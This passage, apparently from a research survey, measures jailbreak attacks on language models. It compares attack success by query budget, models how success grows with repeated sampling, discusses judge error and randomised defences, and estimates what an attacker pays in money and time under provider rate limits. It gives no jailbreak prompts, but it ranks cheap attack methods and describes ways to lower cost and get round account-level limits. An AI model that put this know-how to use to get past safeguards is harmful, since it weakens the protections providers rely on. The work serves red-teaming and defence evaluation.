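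How much the attacker changes a prompt still matters somewhat, because a prompt that gets an answer to a different question is useless. TAP removes such prompts with an off-topic check, but the check only limits how far a prompt may stray and doesn't require the attacker to find the one that strays least.

An attacker model has also learned, before its first query, how people phrase requests and persuade each other, because it was trained on a huge amount of text. It can therefore leave out most of the prompts that have no chance of working. Lowd and Meek's algorithm, by contrast, treated the 23,000 words in the dictionary only as features to try.

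Experiments by Chao and colleagues give this explanation some support. They normally gave the attacker model examples of possible approaches. Without them, the success rate against PaLM 2 fell only from 72% to 70%, but successful runs took an average of 21.3 queries instead of 14.6. Leaving out the note on how to improve the last prompt lowered the success rate to 56%. These results indicate that guidance and reasoning help, but they don't measure how much the model's general knowledge of language contributes.

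Human knowledge can also reduce the number of queries needed. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates written by researchers, disguises a request as a programming task. He et al. found that the first template alone jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B on 62% of requests. CodeAttack has no attacker model and does not adapt to the target's answers, so the low query count must come from its designers' knowledge of what works. Spammers who chose words from public lists saved queries in much the same way.

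An attacker may also learn more from a written refusal than from a spam filter's verdict. The refusal can show whether the subject, the wording or the stated purpose triggered it, and the attacker can revise the prompt accordingly. Kaneko and Baldwin provide the best evidence that attackers need fewer queries when responses are more informative. For attacks that used the responses, including PAIR, doubling the estimated information per response cut the number of queries roughly in half on all seven models.

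However, even the most restricted attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment saw the target's full answer, so it is still an inference that a written refusal helps an attacker more than being told only that the prompt failed. A direct test would run PAIR twice, once as usual and once with the target's answers hidden from the attacker model.

Other results suggest that reading refusals isn't essential. Best-of-N sampling ignores them and still jailbreaks many requests. Chao and colleagues found that long conversations added little, although their attacker model had more refusals to learn from as the conversation went on. In He and colleagues' tests, however, PAIR jailbroke 0.8% of requests with its first query and 29.8% within five. That gain may have come from learning from the refusals or simply from having more tries.

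### Comparing attacks at the same number of queries

PAIR's designers allowed it 60 queries at first and 90 later, while TAP's settings permitted several hundred. A success rate from one paper is therefore hard to compare with a rate from another. In August 2026, He and colleagues published a comparison in which every attack had the same limit. They measured ASR@B, the attack success rate at budget *B*:

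ASR@*B* = requests jailbroken within *B* queries each / all requests

If an attack succeeds on 90 of 200 requests within ten queries each, its attack success rate at ten queries (ASR@10) is 45%. Plotting this rate for every budget from 1 to 100 queries shows how quickly the attack succeeds.

He and colleagues compared 11 attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Three of the attacks were sets of fixed templates, one was Best-of-N sampling, and seven used the same small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the attacker. The five targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Llama Guard 4 judged the answers. Each attack could make up to 100 queries per request and stopped at its first success.

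| Attack | Requests jailbroken | Mean queries, all requests | Mean queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 | 3 |
| CodeAttack, 8 templates | 90.7% | 8 at most | not reported |
| CipherChat, 5 templates | 88.5% | 5 at most | not reported |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 | 29 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 | 15 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% | 48.8 | 22 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 51.2 | 21 |
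| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 | 14 |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 62.4 | 14 |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 80.4 | 29 |
| DeepInception, 8 templates | 24.1% | 8 at most | not reported |

The percentages and the means over all requests are averages across the five models. The last column is calculated from them.

ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and embeds it in another task, performed far better than the other attacker-model methods. Two sets of fixed templates ranked next, then random variation. Elaborate search seems to have added little in many of these cases, although writing the templates also took human work that a query count leaves out.

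Which attack looks better can depend on the query budget. In a test of 200 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had jailbroken 60.5% after five queries and Best-of-N 43.5%, a difference of 34 requests. After 100 queries, Best-of-N was ahead with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%, a difference of only nine requests. He et al. warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget.

Results on a second test collection, JailbreakBench, were similar. Averaged over the five models, TAP led Best-of-N 36.4% to 27.2% at five queries, the two were level at 30, and Best-of-N led 78.6% to 71.6% at 100. PAIR ranked last of eight attacks at one query, third at five and sixth at 100.

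The comparison may underestimate PAIR. He and colleagues ran it as a sequence of up to 100 revisions, while Chao and colleagues had recommended many conversations of three prompts each because long ones worked badly. PAIR might have kept improving beyond the first few queries if it had restarted more often. The results also depended on the attacker model. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen with a similar-sized Mistral model, PAIR's average on JailbreakBench rose from 54.4% to 62.6%, while Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77.2% to 66.4%.

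Newer targets were harder to jailbreak. He and colleagues also tested some of the attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 JailbreakBench requests, a limit of 20 queries and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack, 8 templates | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |

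No attack in the table was the best against all three. TAP's 12% success rate against Gemini works out to at least 147 queries per jailbreak, since each of the 88 failed runs used 20 queries. The figures don't measure how well these attacks would do with 100 queries, and Best-of-N in particular tends to need many attempts.

### Averages that include failures

PAIR's mean in the first of these two tables is 47.8 queries, although its successful runs averaged about 14. It failed on 39.2% of requests, and each failure counted as 100 queries, so failures account for 39.2 of the 47.8.

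With a limit of 200 and no further successes, its mean would have risen to 87, even though it succeeded just as quickly.

Leaving out the failures causes a different problem, because it can make a method that succeeds on harder requests look less efficient. In successful runs, PAIR averaged 14 queries and Best-of-N averaged 29, but Best-of-N also jailbroke many requests on which PAIR failed, and its late successes raised its average.

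Some mean query counts in the repeat test with the Mistral attacker do not fit He and colleagues' counting rule. For example, TAP is listed with a 71% success rate and a mean of 18.1 queries against GPT-4o, but the 29% of attempts that failed should alone have added 29 queries to the mean. The corresponding figures in the main test do not have this problem, so they are safer to use.

### Fewer queries to the target, more calls to the attacker model

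ReNeLLM needs very few queries partly because it prepares each prompt extensively before sending it. A filter rejects versions that no longer appear harmful, so the attacker model may have to rewrite a prompt repeatedly. For each attack, He and colleagues recorded the smallest query limit at which it reached a given success rate, and the average number of attacker calls it made within that limit. The following figures are for Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench.

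| Attack | Query limit for 60% success | Mean attacker calls | Query limit for 90% success | Mean attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | not reached |

An attacker could jailbreak 60% of requests with one query each using ReNeLLM, or with up to 13 queries each using PAIR, which makes about ten fewer attacker calls.

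To reach 90% success, Rainbow Teaming needs about ten fewer attacker calls than ReNeLLM, but its query limit has to be 82 instead of four. TAP needs more attacker calls and a higher query limit than either, but it did better than ReNeLLM against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The trade-off between queries and attacker calls can also be much smaller. On Llama 3.1 70B, with Mistral as the attacker model and HarmBench requests, ReNeLLM reached 60% success with one query and 3.83 attacker calls. PAIR needed a limit of seven queries and 3.79 attacker calls to reach the same rate, so almost any attacker would prefer ReNeLLM in that setting.

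The count of attacker calls leaves out some of the attacker's work. He and colleagues excluded calls to the judge and to the filter that checks ReNeLLM's prompts. They also did not count the human effort of writing templates, so CodeAttack appears to take no work beyond its eight queries.

### Adding up computation

Some researchers combine these resources into one number, an estimate of the total floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). The total covers the attacker model, target and judge, as well as any calculations with the target's weights. This lets them compare GCG with PAIR without counting a quick check of a candidate string as equal to a full written answer.

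He and colleagues object that two attacks that use the same amount of computation may differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker. If a query to a large target takes 100 times as much computation as a call to a small attacker model, an attack with 100 queries and no calls to the attacker model uses the same computation as one with five queries and 9,500 calls. If the provider closes an account after 20 flagged queries, the first attacker may lose five accounts and the second none.

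Researchers can count queries to a closed model exactly, but they can only estimate the computation behind them because companies generally don't disclose it. Total computation is useful for studying how efficiently a search uses hardware, but it is a poor measure of how hard a provider can make the search.

### A discount for late successes

The discount that *Beyond Attack Success Rate* proposed in October 2026 depends only on queries to the target. Each successful run receives

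score = 1 − *c* × (*K* / *N*)²

where *K* is the number of queries after the first, *N* is the maximum number of additional queries and *c* sets the size of the discount. A failed run scores zero. The attack's overall score is the average over all requests.

The experiments used *c* = 0.2, so a success scored 1 on the first query, 0.95 halfway through the budget and 0.8 on the last query. With such a small discount, an attack that jailbreaks 60% of requests on the last query scores 48% and ranks above one that jailbreaks 47% on the first query, which scores 47%. The faster attack would be much more dangerous to a provider that bans accounts after a few flagged queries.

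The discount did not separate early successes from late ones in the PAIR experiments. PAIR's success rates on three small open models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its discounted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each score is exactly 0.8 times the success rate, as it would be if every jailbreak had used the whole budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* confirms that PAIR ran for all 20 iterations.

The discount also depends on each attack's step limit. GCG had 250 steps and PAIR had 20, so success at about the twentieth step reduces GCG's credit by roughly 0.1% and PAIR's by 20%. One GCG step can also involve hundreds of candidate prompts. GCG's score uses the step that produced the best string, even though the program continued to the end of its budget.

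A larger value of *c* would penalize slow attacks more, but there is no obvious way to choose *c*. The curve of ASR@*B* avoids that choice, because each provider can look up the success rate at the number of queries it expects to allow an attacker, such as ten or 100.

### The judge decides when the search ends

The judge's errors matter more in a long search, because each extra answer is another that it could wrongly count as harmful. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack that never gets a harmful answer would appear to succeed on about 5% of requests within five queries and 63% within 100. Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge that correctly rejects one refusal will usually reject a similar one. But comparisons at large query budgets may still overstate the success of attacks such as Best-of-N that send many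 different variants.

A search can also find prompts whose answers satisfy the judge without being useful to the attacker. In the TAP experiments, GPT-4's judgments determined which prompts were kept, when the search ended and whether it had succeeded. Mehrotra and colleagues also checked the answers themselves and found qualitatively similar results, which makes it less likely that TAP was mainly exploiting GPT-4's mistakes. Kaneko and Baldwin used a looser test, counting an answer as a jailbreak if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged it in any harmful category, so an answer could pass without giving the attacker what they had asked for.

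He and colleagues' results for CodeAttack allow a more direct comparison of judges, because its templates are fixed and its success rate cannot change after eight queries. On the same JailbreakBench requests, it succeeded against the smaller gpt-oss model 89% of the time according to Llama Guard 4 and 86% according to GPT-4o. Against the larger model, the rates were 82% and 76%. The differences between the judges are small compared with the gaps between most of the attacks.

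A judge's instructions can affect the results more than the choice of model. GPT-4o counted 11 of CodeAttack's 100 attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro as full successes. When instructed instead to rate each final answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was, GPT-4o gave the 100 attempts an average of 0.014. The 11 counted as successes therefore averaged no more than about 0.13, so most of them probably contained little that an attacker could use.

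## Repeated sampling and how success grows with the number of attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N sampling, in which a program randomly alters the letters and capitalization of a request and sends the result to the target. The program repeats this with a fresh alteration each time, until the target gives a harmful answer or it has made N attempts. It has no attacker model and does not use refusals to adjust later attempts, so they are no better chosen than the first.

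Hughes and colleagues sent up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 HarmBench requests. They jailbroke GPT-4o on 89% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50%. When they sent each request once without changes, the rates were 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. With 100 attempts per request, the rates were 50% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged to remove false alarms. They counted an answer as a success if it contained any relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

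These were leading models in 2024. On newer models, He and colleagues found low success rates, but they made only 20 attempts per request, so their results are weak evidence of what 10,000 attempts would achieve.

The random alterations account for much of the success. Hughes and colleagues compared altered requests with the same unaltered request sent 500 times at temperature 1, a setting at which the model chooses words with some randomness, so its answers vary. On three models, the altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often.

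Repeating a request without changing it can be enough to jailbreak a model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8. None succeeded on a single attempt, but after 100 attempts each, half had produced an answer that the study's stricter judge counted as a jailbreak.

No particular alteration seems to be responsible for the successes. Hughes and colleagues looked for features that set the successful variants apart and found none. When they sent successful variants again at temperature 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a harmful answer only 15% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46%. The request itself mattered more, since requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on the others too.

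### Why success grows slowly

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *N* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. It falls exponentially, because every further 100 attempts multiply it by 0.37.

The success rates in the experiments grew much more slowly than this. Hughes and colleagues found that they roughly followed

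−log(ASR) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, in which making ten times as many attempts always multiplies the left side by the same factor. For GPT-4o, the curve through 50% at 100 attempts and 89% at 10,000 has a *b* of about 0.39, and it gives 75% at 1,000. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so that share falls as a power of *N*.

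In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the data from Hughes and colleagues to confirm that the failure rate on each individual request falls exponentially with more attempts. They explained that the average across requests falls more slowly because some requests are far harder than others.

Suppose a test set has three requests with success probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.01% per attempt. After 100 attempts at each, the first has almost certainly succeeded, while the second has a 37% chance of still having failed and the third a 99% chance. The average failure rate is 45% after 100 attempts, 30% after 1,000 and 12% after 10,000. It falls more slowly as attempts increase because the easier requests succeed early, and by 1,000 attempts nearly all of the remaining failure rate is due to the third request.

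### Averaging over many requests

A real test set has many levels of difficulty, which we can represent with a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The density at *p* is proportional to

*p*^(*α* − 1) · (1 − *p*)^(*β* − 1)

If *α* is below 1, many requests have a success probability close to zero.

To find the average failure rate, we multiply this density by (1 − *p*)^*N* and add up over all values of *p*. The multiplication only changes *β* to *β* + *N*, so the result is another Beta curve with a known area. Dividing by the area under the original curve gives

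failure after *N* attempts = [Γ(*α* + *β*) · Γ(*β* + *N*)] / [Γ(*β*) · Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *N*, the two terms containing *N* shrink to about *N*^(−*α*), and the rest is a constant. Failure therefore falls roughly as *N*^(−*α*).

With *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 30, the mean success probability is about 1%, but half of the requests have a probability below about 1 in 400, and 19% are below 1 in 10,000. The table compares this with a test set in which every request has a probability of exactly 1%.

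| Attempts per request | Failure with Beta(0.3, 30) | Failure if every *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 92% | 90% |
| 100 | 64% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 17% | practically zero |

These two cases would look the same in a test with one attempt per request. In the Beta case, halving the share of requests that still fail eventually takes about ten times as many attempts. Reducing that share to 5% would take about 640,000 attempts per request, compared with 299 if every request had a 1% chance of success on each attempt.

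Schaeffer and colleagues proved that failure falls as *N*^(−*b*) whenever the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. The result therefore does not require a Beta distribution. The exponent depends on the test set as well as the model, since failure falls more slowly when the set has more requests that are nearly impossible.

Their result also explains an exception in the original experiments, where failures on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so the set had no extremely hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

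### Forecasting from fewer attempts

If the curve has a known shape, a developer can estimate the risk from a large attack without running it. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text prompts, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually succeeded often.

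Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, based a forecasting method on the Beta distribution and called it SABER. It counts the successes in *n* attempts at each request, finds the *α* and *β* that best explain the counts, and then extrapolates with

failure at *N* = failure at *n* · (*n* / *N*)^*α*

For example, if 30% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the forecast after 1,000 attempts is 15%.

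SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Its average error across three attacks, two target models and two judges was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, but many such requests do succeed with more attempts. With random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the actual success rate was 92.6%, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

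SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one test, it predicted that 95% success would take 466 attempts per request, and the actual number was 484. Its other two predictions were off by 12% and 19%.

These curves can cross, so a test with a single attempt may rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini: random text changes and ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings that an attacker adds to a request. ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it at 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

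In the SABER paper, Feng and colleagues describe a small *α* as a sign that risk grows rapidly, but in their formula a small *α* makes failures fall slowly.

### The dispute over the power law

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argued that a strong enough attack changes the shape of the curve. Their formula for large *N* is

failure ≈ *c* · *N*^(−*ν*) · e^(−*μN*)

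where *c*, *ν* and *μ* are constants. The value of *μ* depends on the hardest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to certain failure, *μ* is zero and the formula is a power law. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success on each attempt, *μ* is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates.

Halder and colleagues tested this by sending each request repeatedly, with and without an added jailbreak string. On several open models, the share of requests that had failed on every attempt fell as a power law without the string and exponentially with a strong one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the request most likely to get a safe answer got one with a probability of about 1 without the string and 0.9 with it. At 0.9, at most 0.5% of requests would still have failed after 50 attempts. For a stronger OpenAI model, the decline followed a power law even with the string,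 so the switch to exponential decline depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model.

The paper also reproduces both patterns in a mathematical model from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, the added string acts like a magnetic field that pulls the answers toward an unsafe group. A weak field produces the power law, and a strong field produces the exponential growth.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenged both the power law and the explanation for the exponential phase. Biroli sent 10,000 variants of each of 400 harmful requests to two small Qwen models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli attributes this to the logarithm of *p* following a bell curve across requests. Fewer requests then have a *p* extremely close to zero than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising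 as the attack continues.

Biroli fitted his curve to the results from 100 variants and predicted the share of requests that would still fail after 10,000 variants. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and almost 2 for the Beta method on the two models. This supports his curve, but forecasting this way does not save developers any queries, because the fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 per request, three times as many as the attack it predicted.

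Biroli attributed the exponential phase to the limited size of the test sets. In the example with three requests, only the hardest one still contributes noticeably to the average failure rate after 10,000 attempts. From then on, the average falls exponentially, as it would for a single request, and reaches 0.002% by 100,000 attempts. A fourth request with a success probability of one in a million would have delayed the exponential decline. Biroli found the same effect in random subsets of his 400 requests, where the decline became exponential sooner for smaller subsets.

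This does not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli did not test strings like theirs. A strong string makes the hardest request easier, so the exponential phase would start earlier even if Biroli is right about its cause. Repeating the Halder experiment with larger and larger test sets could settle the question. If the exponential phase starts later each time, the size of the set is responsible, but if it starts at about the same point, the attack probably gives every request a minimum chance of success.

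Biroli's experiments also have limits. Most of them added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker cannot do, although a check with altered characters gave similar results. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. Human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the main judge's decisions to flag an answer as harmful, but they agreed with 79% of a stricter judge's flags, and the forecasts held up with that judge too.

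The errors in earlier forecasts fit his claim that failures fall faster than a power law. Hughes and colleagues' predictions were too low where success was high, and of the 12 SABER predictions for 1,000 attempts, nine were too low and two were too high. Small test sets could also have caused these errors. Either way, the power law seems adequate for predicting results at ten times as many attempts, but a developer who used it to extrapolate from 100 attempts to a million would probably underestimate how many of the tested requests would succeed.

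The dispute matters much less to an attacker who wants one particular answer, because each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average.

### Attempts that are only copies

All of these formulas assume that each attempt is a new draw. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one of their experiments violated this assumption. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0, so the 100 answers amounted to one attempt repeated. Reading the answers did not reveal the mistake, because each was a genuine response from the model.

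They raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the tests. In the main tests, typically at least 97 out of 100 answers to each request were then distinct. They now recommend checking how many answers to each request are distinct.

If the attempts do differ, researchers can use stored answers to estimate how long an attacker would have to wait for a success. Suppose *k* of *M* stored answers are jailbreaks and the attacker receives them in random order. The expected number of queries up to and including the first success is

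(*M* + 1) / (*k* + 1)

The *k* successes divide the *M* − *k* failures into *k* + 1 groups, counting those before the first success and after the last. On average the groups are the same size, so (*M* − *k*) / (*k* + 1) failures come before the first success. Adding one query for the success itself gives the formula. With four successes in 100 answers, the first success takes 20.2 queries on average, and with one success it takes 50.5.

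Zhang and colleagues tested three undefended models and found that, among requests that eventually succeeded, the medians were 11.2 to 25.2 queries for randomly altered text and 1.5 to 1.8 for requests disguised as programming tasks. If the 100 answers are identical, the number of successes, *k*, can only be 0 or 100, and the calculation counts one attempt as a hundred.

### When randomness helps the defender

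In 2010, Nelson and colleagues expected randomized filters to be harder to evade. This makes sense when the attacker is trying to locate a boundary and has to repeat each test.

A jailbreaker who needs only one harmful answer can sometimes get it without any search, by resending the same prompt. If a filter blocks the prompt 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one gets through. Resending doesn't help if the filter always blocks that prompt.

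Randomness is a bigger problem for a spammer. A spammer who finds a message that passes the filter 10% of the time still reaches only a tenth of the recipients. Someone looking for a universal jailbreak has a similar problem, because they want a method that works reliably on many requests.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much randomness in a defense's verdict helps a jailbreaker by comparing two defenses that ask a language model whether a request is harmful. SAGE has the target model judge the request and answer it in a single response, so at temperature 1 the verdict can change between attempts. SelfDefend uses a separate model at temperature 0, so the verdict on a given prompt stays the same.

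For each request, Zhang and colleagues sent one disguised prompt 100 times with the target model at temperature 1 and another 100 times at temperature 0. The table gives the number of requests jailbroken, out of 100, at each temperature.

| Target | No defense, 1 → 0 | SAGE, 1 → 0 | SelfDefend, 1 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
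| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 reduced the number of jailbreaks by 12% to 24% without a defense, 17% to 38% with SelfDefend, and 44% to 100% with SAGE. The drop without a defense shows how much the attacker had gained from variation in the answers alone. The drop was larger with SAGE most likely because each attempt at temperature 1 had also drawn a new verdict. However, changing the temperature can affect what a model tends to answer as well as how much its answers vary. On the 70B model, the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend was too uncertain to establish.

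A random verdict can also make a defense look stronger than it is. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%. But over 100 attempts per request, SAGE failed at least once on 12 requests and Llama Guard on 10. These rates imply that roughly 20 attempts got past SAGE and 440 got past Llama Guard. An attacker needs only one success per request, so Llama Guard's other 430 failures made little difference.

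Keeping the verdict fixed does not stop an attacker who changes the prompt. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, a disguised prompt with fixed wording got past Llama Guard on 13 of 100 requests, and varying the wording inside the disguise raised this to 57. Zhang and colleagues also tried to make random variants identical by standardizing capital letters and spacing, but all 100 variants of the typical request still differed from one another.

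Removing the randomness from the target's answers also may not help much if the attacker varies the prompts. When Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N at temperature 0 instead of 1, the success rate on text prompts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Biroli proposed a formula for the effect of temperature, in which the chance that a variant succeeds is

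*p* = e^(−*A* − *h*/*T*)

Here *A* is a barrier set by the request, *h* is a barrier that depends on the variant, and *T* is the temperature. If *A* is 1 and *h* is 2, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts *p* from 5% to 0.7%. The formula predicted success rates well at four temperatures not used to fit it. But it implies that no attack succeeds at temperature 0, which contradicts what Hughes and colleagues found on other models.

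Randomness is more useful to a defender who makes the random choice once and keeps it secret. Lee and colleagues' image detector selects which parts of a picture to compare this way, and Głuch and Urbanke's bounds also rely on a hidden training set. The attacker has to use queries to learn about the choice, and repeating a query does not change it. If a chatbot provider randomly assigned each account one of several filters and never changed it, an attacker would need a new account to have a chance at a different filter, because repeating a query on the same account would not change the filter's verdict.

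## What queries cost in money and time, and attacks that avoid them

Best-of-N sampling may need thousands of attempts at one request, but each attempt costs little. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's strongest models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer costs 1.2 cents, so 20 attempts cost 24 cents and 10,000 cost $120.

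The total depends on the length of the answers, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. If the model refused every time in 50 tokens, 10,000 attempts would cost $30. The choice of model matters even more. With full-length answers, 10,000 attempts would cost $240 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $3 on Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model on the list. The attacker also needs a judge to identify the successful attempts, but using Haiku to judge all 10,000 prompts and answers would add about a dollar.

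Anthropic charges half price for requests that customers submit in a batch and collect later. This discount suits Best-of-N better than PAIR, because no Best-of-N attempt depends on an earlier answer. However, an attacker who submits 10,000 attempts in one batch pays for all of them, about $60, even if the tenth succeeds.

At the full Opus price, an attack like the one Hughes and colleagues ran on GPT-4o would cost at most $1.20 per request to reach a 50% success rate and $120 to reach 89%.

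### How much rate limits slow an attack

At 50 requests a minute, 10,000 attempts would take three hours and 20 minutes. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page listed much higher limits in December 2026. Even on the lowest of its three standard tiers, a customer could send Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute and receive up to 400,000 output tokens a minute. The token limit is the more restrictive one here, because 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would total five million tokens and take 12.5 minutes.

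The table shows what each tier allows for Opus 5.5. The times and numbers of attempts assume 500 tokens each way at full price.

| Tier | Output tokens per minute | Time for 10,000 attempts | Monthly spending cap | Attempts within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400,000 | 12.5 minutes | $500 | 41,700 |
| Build | 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | $1,000 | 83,300 |
| Scale | 2,000,000 | 2.5 minutes | $200,000 | 16.7 million |

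On the Start tier, the spending cap restricts a large attack more than the rate limit does. An attacker querying at the rate limit would reach the $500 cap in 52 minutes and then have to wait until the next month, unless Anthropic raised the cap. $500 is enough for about four requests at 10,000 attempts each, or more than 400 at 100 attempts each.

Two other rules could slow a new customer. Anthropic may start them on an evaluation tier with lower limits, which rise as they build up a history of use. It describes these starting limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. It also restricts how quickly a customer's usage can grow from one minute to the next, except in batches.

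Anthropic uses the limits to prevent abuse, manage its computing capacity, share it fairly among customers and protect them from accidental overspending. It also tries not to disrupt common patterns of use. These aims make it hard to set a limit that would seriously delay a jailbreaker. To make 10,000 attempts take a month, a provider would have to allow only 333 requests a day, or about one every four minutes, which would make the service useless to most businesses. A full PAIR search of 60 queries would still take only a little over four hours.

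The limits apply to a whole organization, so creating extra access keys does not raise them. An attacker who wants to run several searches at full speed needs separate accounts.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

These calculations cover one harmful request at a time. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which works on many requests. FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, along with a few of its own. It randomly combined these into 1,000 candidates and tested them on four leading models. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

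Of the 1,000 candidates, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline prices, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are the amount spent on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks found.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop on finding it, so that average is not quite what an attacker would pay. The researchers therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time. This attacker first tests each candidate on eight requests and discards it if fewer than four succeed. Otherwise, the attacker tests it on 95 more, for a total of 103, and stops at the first candidate that works on at least 75%. The researchers chose 103 because that many tests can distinguish fairly reliably between success rates of 85% and 75%. They compared this screening attacker with a blind attacker, who runs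 all 103 tests on every candidate.

The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for duplicates

Suppose a query costs one cent, one candidate in ten survives the first eight tests, and one in 100 passes the whole process. The screening attacker averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate. Trying 100 candidates takes 1,750 queries and costs $17.50, compared with 10,300 queries and $103 for the blind attacker.

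The last quantity raises the price when most of the successful candidates are variations on one technique. If it is 2, the screening attacker's cost rises to $35. This correction is hard to justify for an attacker who draws at random from the same pool, because drawing one of ten similar successes is as likely as drawing one of ten different ones. It makes more sense for an attacker whose own collection might lack that technique.

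The table gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak in each domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screening | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosive | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
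| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

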